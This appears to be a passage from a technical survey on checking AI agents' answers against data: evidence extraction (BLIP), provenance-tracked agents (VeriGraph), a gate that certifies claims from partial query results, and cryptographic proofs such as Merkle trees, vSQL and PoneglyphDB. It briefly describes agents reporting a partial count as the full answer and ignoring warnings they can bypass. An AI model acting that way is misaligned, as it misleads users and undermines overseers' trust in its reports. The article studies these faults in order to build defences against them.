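BLIP's evidence always reproduced the answer because the method only keeps passages that do. The sentences GPT-4o named when asked for the evidence behind an answer reproduced it 65% to 79% of the time. A test on tables is more informative because the researchers knew which rows held the evidence. BLIP found exactly those rows for 96% to 100% of questions, depending on the set, and GPT-4o did so for 62% to 79%.

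Evidence that reproduces an answer can still be poor evidence. If the answer is the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, BLIP might return only the number 3, because 3 alone gives the same average, while a database would list all five values. When a model gives the right publication year for a paper, one passage that reproduces the year is a reference-list entry for a different paper. If the model's answer is wrong, BLIP will find the text that reproduces the error, which may help a reader notice it.

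The method also doesn't establish that the model relied on that passage when it read the full text, which is what Wallat and colleagues mean by a faithful citation. But it could reveal that some answers came from the model's memory. If a model says Berlin is the capital of Germany regardless of the text it receives, BLIP could delete every sentence without changing the answer, and the empty result would show that the model didn't need the text to answer.

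### Building the evidence during the work

In *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the agent records its evidence as it works. It analyses data by writing Python code, and software records which variables each calculation used. The agent must attach each factual statement to an existing variable, and when it draws a conclusion, it must name the earlier statements that support it and explain the step. A reader can trace each statement in the final answer back to the data files.

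A claim that third-quarter revenue grew 12.3% would link to the calculation and, through it, to the transaction tables. The software checks that the variable exists, but not that the sentence describes it correctly, so it would still accept the sentence if the agent had used second-quarter data by mistake. A reviewer could find the mistake by following the link, without reading the whole transcript.

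The team trained a model with 8 billion parameters to work this way and measured its grounding rate, the share of claims in an answer that a judge could recover from the evidence the system exposed. VeriGraph reached 87.6%, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.4 with Python, the best ordinary agent on this measure. The 14-point lead reported in the paper is over Claude 4.5 Opus, which had the best overall task score of the ordinary agents but a lower grounding rate than GPT-5.4. VeriGraph and Claude 4.5 Opus had similar overall task scores, 73.7 and 73.2.

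Two variants of the training show that good grounding and good answers are separate goals. A model trained on single steps but never on a full worked task reached a grounding rate of 95.0%, but its overall task score was only 37.8. Its claims had support but often didn't answer the question. In the other variant, the last stage of training rewarded only the final result. Jin and colleagues found that this stage lowered the grounding rate from 85.3% to 76.5% and also lowered the task score.

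### What can an agent conclude from 100 of 343 accounts?

Records of this kind trace an answer to its evidence. Zhang also wants the system to check whether the evidence is enough. Using his certain-answer test, the system would mark each claim as certified, refuted or open. A claim is open if the missing rows could decide it either way.

In his example of the 343 accounts, suppose 12 of the 100 that the database delivered are in Texas and none is in Ohio. The verdicts depend on whether the database reported the total:

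| Claim | Exact total of 343 reported | No total reported |
|---|---|---|
| 343 accounts were reachable | Certified | Open |
| 100 accounts were reachable | Refuted | Open |
| At least 100 accounts were reachable | Certified | Certified |
| Exactly 12 of them are in Texas | Open | Open |
| Fewer than 300 of them are in Texas | Certified | Open |
| None of them is in Ohio | Open | Open |

The page shows 12 Texan accounts, and any number of the 243 missing accounts could also be in Texas, so the total could be anything from 12 to 255. More reasoning about the same page can't narrow that range. An agent that counts the page and reports 12 is reporting the lowest possible value. It should have queried the database for the number of Texan accounts or fetched the remaining rows.

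Zhang gives similar rules for other operations. The largest balance overall is at least as large as the largest on the page. If the page is sorted from highest to lowest balance, its top ten are also the top ten of the full result. To bound a total, the system needs to know the possible range of the missing values. If the 100 balances add up to $200,000 and every balance is between $0 and $10,000, the full total is between $200,000 and $2,630,000, a range that is correct but probably too wide to use.

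A certified claim can also become outdated. Zhang points out that after the March 10 correction, it would be unsafe for a system to keep the old answer just because none of the 343 stored accounts had changed. The corrected data could make an account reachable that wasn't in the old result. He would have the system record everything the answer depended on, including data that produced no row, and mark the answer "possibly stale" when any of it changes.

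#### Blocking unsupported claims

Zhang argues that agents will ignore a warning if they can, so he proposes a gate between the agent and the user. The agent would submit each claim in a fixed form, citing the query result behind it. Ordinary software would check the claim by the rules above and release only what the result supports. The software would also write the checked numbers into the final text, so the agent couldn't submit 343 and then write 100. Prose with no checkable claim would reach the user marked as uncertified.

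Zhang's paper sets out a research agenda and reports no working system or test of the full design. Several parts already exist. Databases can log changes and track the origin of results, and Zhang cites research on binding the numbers in a text to verified values. Nobody knows how much ordinary language such a gate could handle. A claim like "transfers rose because of the new policy" is much harder to put into a fixed form than a count.

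A gate would also block some useful answers. Zhang cites a comparison from security research in which one provably secure agent design solved 77% of a benchmark's tasks and an undefended agent solved 84%. The answers a system releases can also have a higher error rate than requests overall. If 5% of all requests would lead to an error and the system answers only 20% of requests, up to 0.05 / 0.20 = 25% of the released answers could be wrong.

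The gate can't detect whether the query matched the question, for example whether "during March" meant when the transfers happened or when someone recorded them. It also can't check whether the database's report is correct. If the software that connects the agent to the database wrongly reports a total of 343, the gate will certify 343.

### Proving that a row belongs to a dataset

Cryptography can reduce how much an agent has to trust the software that delivers its data. A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length code called a hash, and changing one digit produces a completely different hash. Designers of these functions aim to make it infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash. An agent that has the correct hash of a file can therefore detect any change to the file.

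A digital signature links the hash to a publisher. The publisher keeps a private key, distributes a matching public key, and uses the private key to compute a signature from the file's hash. An agent that has the right public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file, which confirms who issued the data and that it hasn't changed since it was signed.

To check a signature on a whole table, however, an agent would need the whole table. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. Here is one for Monowi's last four census figures, where H is the hash function:

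```
               root = H(h12, h34)
              /                  \
     h12 = H(h1, h2)        h34 = H(h3, h4)
      /         \            /         \
     h1         h2          h3         h4
  1990: 6    2000: 2     2010: 1    2020: 2
```

Suppose the Census Bureau signed and published only the root. A database could prove that the row for 2020 belongs to the dataset by sending the agent that row along with h3 and h12. The agent hashes the row to get h4, combines h3 and h4 to get h34, and combines h12 and h34 to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, the row is genuine. If someone had changed the 2 to a 1, h4 would be different, and so would h34 and the computed root.

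The proof stays small as the table grows, because each extra hash doubles the number of rows the tree can hold. For about a million rows, the agent needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with a common function that produces 32-byte hashes.

### Why is it harder to prove that nothing is missing?

Suppose an agent asks a database in which of these years Monowi had fewer than three residents. The correct answer is 2000, 2010 and 2020. The database could return only 2000 and 2020, each with a valid proof, and the agent could not tell from the proofs that 2010 was missing, because each proof covers only one row.

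The vSQL paper accidentally includes an example of an incomplete result. The rows it prints for Kate, Lisa and Alice in its join are correct, but Leo's row is missing, even though his employee number, 2117, is in both tables.

For simple queries, sorting lets a database prove that it hasn't left out any matching rows. If the publisher builds the tree in order of population, the rows are 1, 2, 2 and 6. When asked for populations below three, the database can return the first three rows with their proofs, and also prove that the next row is 6. Since the tree shows that these rows are neighbours, no other population below three could be hidden between them. DNSSEC, the signed version of the internet's system for looking up domain names, uses the same idea to prove that a name doesn't exist. The server returns a signed record showing that the names on either side of the missing one are neighbours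 in the sorted list.

A tree sorted by population doesn't help with a question about dates, and a query that joins several tables and adds up the results doesn't correspond to any single range in a sorted list. Those queries need a proof that the server did the whole calculation correctly.

### Verifiable SQL

In vSQL, a client hands its database to a server and keeps only a short digest, which plays the same role as the root of the tree. The server turns each query into a layered network of additions and multiplications and states the result. The client then sends random challenges that reduce the claim about the result to a claim about the layer before it, and so on back to the original data. The client checks the last claim against the digest.

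Random challenges work because a false calculation would pass very few of them. Joins, for example, require the server to sort a list, and the client must check that the server didn't drop or replace anything. If the original numbers are x₁, …, xₙ and the sorted ones are y₁, …, yₙ, the client picks a random number r and the two sides check that

(x₁ − r)(x₂ − r)…(xₙ − r) = (y₁ − r)(y₂ − r)…(yₙ − r)

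vSQL checks a server's sorted list against the original by subtracting a number r from every entry in each list, multiplying the results, and comparing the two products. If r is 10, the original list 3, 1, 2 gives (−7)(−9)(−8) = −504, and so does the correct sorted list 1, 2, 3. If the server replaced the 2 with another 3, its list would give (−9)(−7)(−7) = −441. A false list of n numbers can pass this check for fewer than n values of r, and vSQL chooses r from more than 10⁷⁶ possible values. *Integrity Authentication for SQL Query Evaluation on Outsourced Databases* (2018), a survey of such methods, notes that the guarantee is not absolute but the chance of error is negligible.

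*PoneglyphDB* (Gu, Fang and Nawab, 2024) describes a later system that also keeps the data private. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the client check that the result is correct without learning anything else about the database. A hospital could prove the average age of its patients without showing any patient's record. The server produces a single proof that any number of clients can check without sending challenges to the server.

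PoneglyphDB's method for joins would have detected that Leo was missing. The server divides each table into rows that have a match in the other table and rows that don't. It proves that the two groups together make up the original table, that every joined pair matches, and that no row in the "no match" group has a match. If the server put Leo in that group, the last proof would fail because 2117 is also in the table of departments.

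#### What do the proofs cost?

Both teams used queries from TPC-H, a standard set of business questions for testing databases:

| | vSQL | PoneglyphDB |
|---|---|---|
| Rows in the largest table | 6 million | 60,000 |
| Time to produce the proof | 2,346 to 5,069 seconds | 161 to 313 seconds |
| Time to check it | 0.13 to 0.51 seconds | 0.62 to 0.74 seconds |
| Data sent for the proof | Under half a megabyte | 9 to 30 kilobytes |
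| Keeps the other data private | No | Yes |

MySQL, an ordinary database, answered the queries in the vSQL paper in 0.67 to 4.16 seconds, so the proofs made them roughly 800 to 7,300 times slower. An agent that ran ten such queries in a row would wait between 6.5 and 14 hours. Checking a proof is fast, but a client that has the data could run the query itself in a few seconds. These proofs are useful mainly when the client can't store the data or isn't allowed to see it.

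The table doesn't show that the newer system is faster, because its largest test had a hundredth as many rows as vSQL's and the teams used different computers. Gu and colleagues also tested a design based on vSQL's methods on their own hardware, and it took 812 to 1,021 seconds for 60,000 rows. The original vSQL took about five times as long for a hundred times as many rows, so their results may understate vSQL's speed.

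Knowledge graphs now have similar systems. *Zero-Knowledge Verifiable Graph Query Evaluation via Expansion-Centric Operator Decomposition* (2025) presents ZKGraph as the first system to prove graph query results using zero-knowledge proofs that need no back-and-forth between prover and verifier. In *VerfGraph* (2026), the owner publishes a digest of the graph before anyone sends a query, and clients check each proof against that digest, so the owner can't switch to a different graph to suit a question.

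Another approach, which requires less computation, is to run the query inside a protected area of a processor, which then certifies the result. The client has to trust the chip's maker instead of relying on mathematics alone.

### Who signs data now?

Signed data is already routine in parts of the internet's infrastructure. DNSSEC signs the records that connect domain names to addresses, and the public logs of website security certificates use Merkle trees to show that nobody has removed or changed an entry. Most web services instead rely on HTTPS, which lets an agent confirm which site it is connected to and protects the data in transit, but does not sign the record itself. An agent that gets a census figure through another server can therefore authenticate that server but not the Census Bureau.

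Signing seems less common in the records that agents keep of their own work. Wang and colleagues compared published descriptions of systems that log or trace agents' actions and found no mention of signatures or other protection against later changes, though the developers may have left such features out of their descriptions. Without such protection, anyone who investigates an agent's mistake has to trust whoever holds the log, which may be the company responsible for the mistake.

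### A valid proof of a false record

PoneglyphDB acknowledges that a server could build a valid proof from an invented database, so it relies on an auditor, such as a regulator, to read the raw data, confirm that it is authentic and check that it matches the published digest. Proofs for later queries can then show that the answers came from the audited data. They can't reveal errors that the auditor missed, and the data needs a new digest whenever it changes.

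Even an honest auditor would probably approve the Monowi figure, and a Census Bureau signature wouldn't make it true. But the signature would stop the Bureau from denying that it had published the number, which could matter if someone relied on it to allocate money.

Signatures could also help with the missing context. The Bureau could include its warning in the signed row, so that the last entry in the tree became "2020: 2, noise added". If a server then passed on the number without the warning, the check would fail, because the hash of the shortened row would not lead to the signed root. The agent would receive the warning with the number, although it would still have to act on it.
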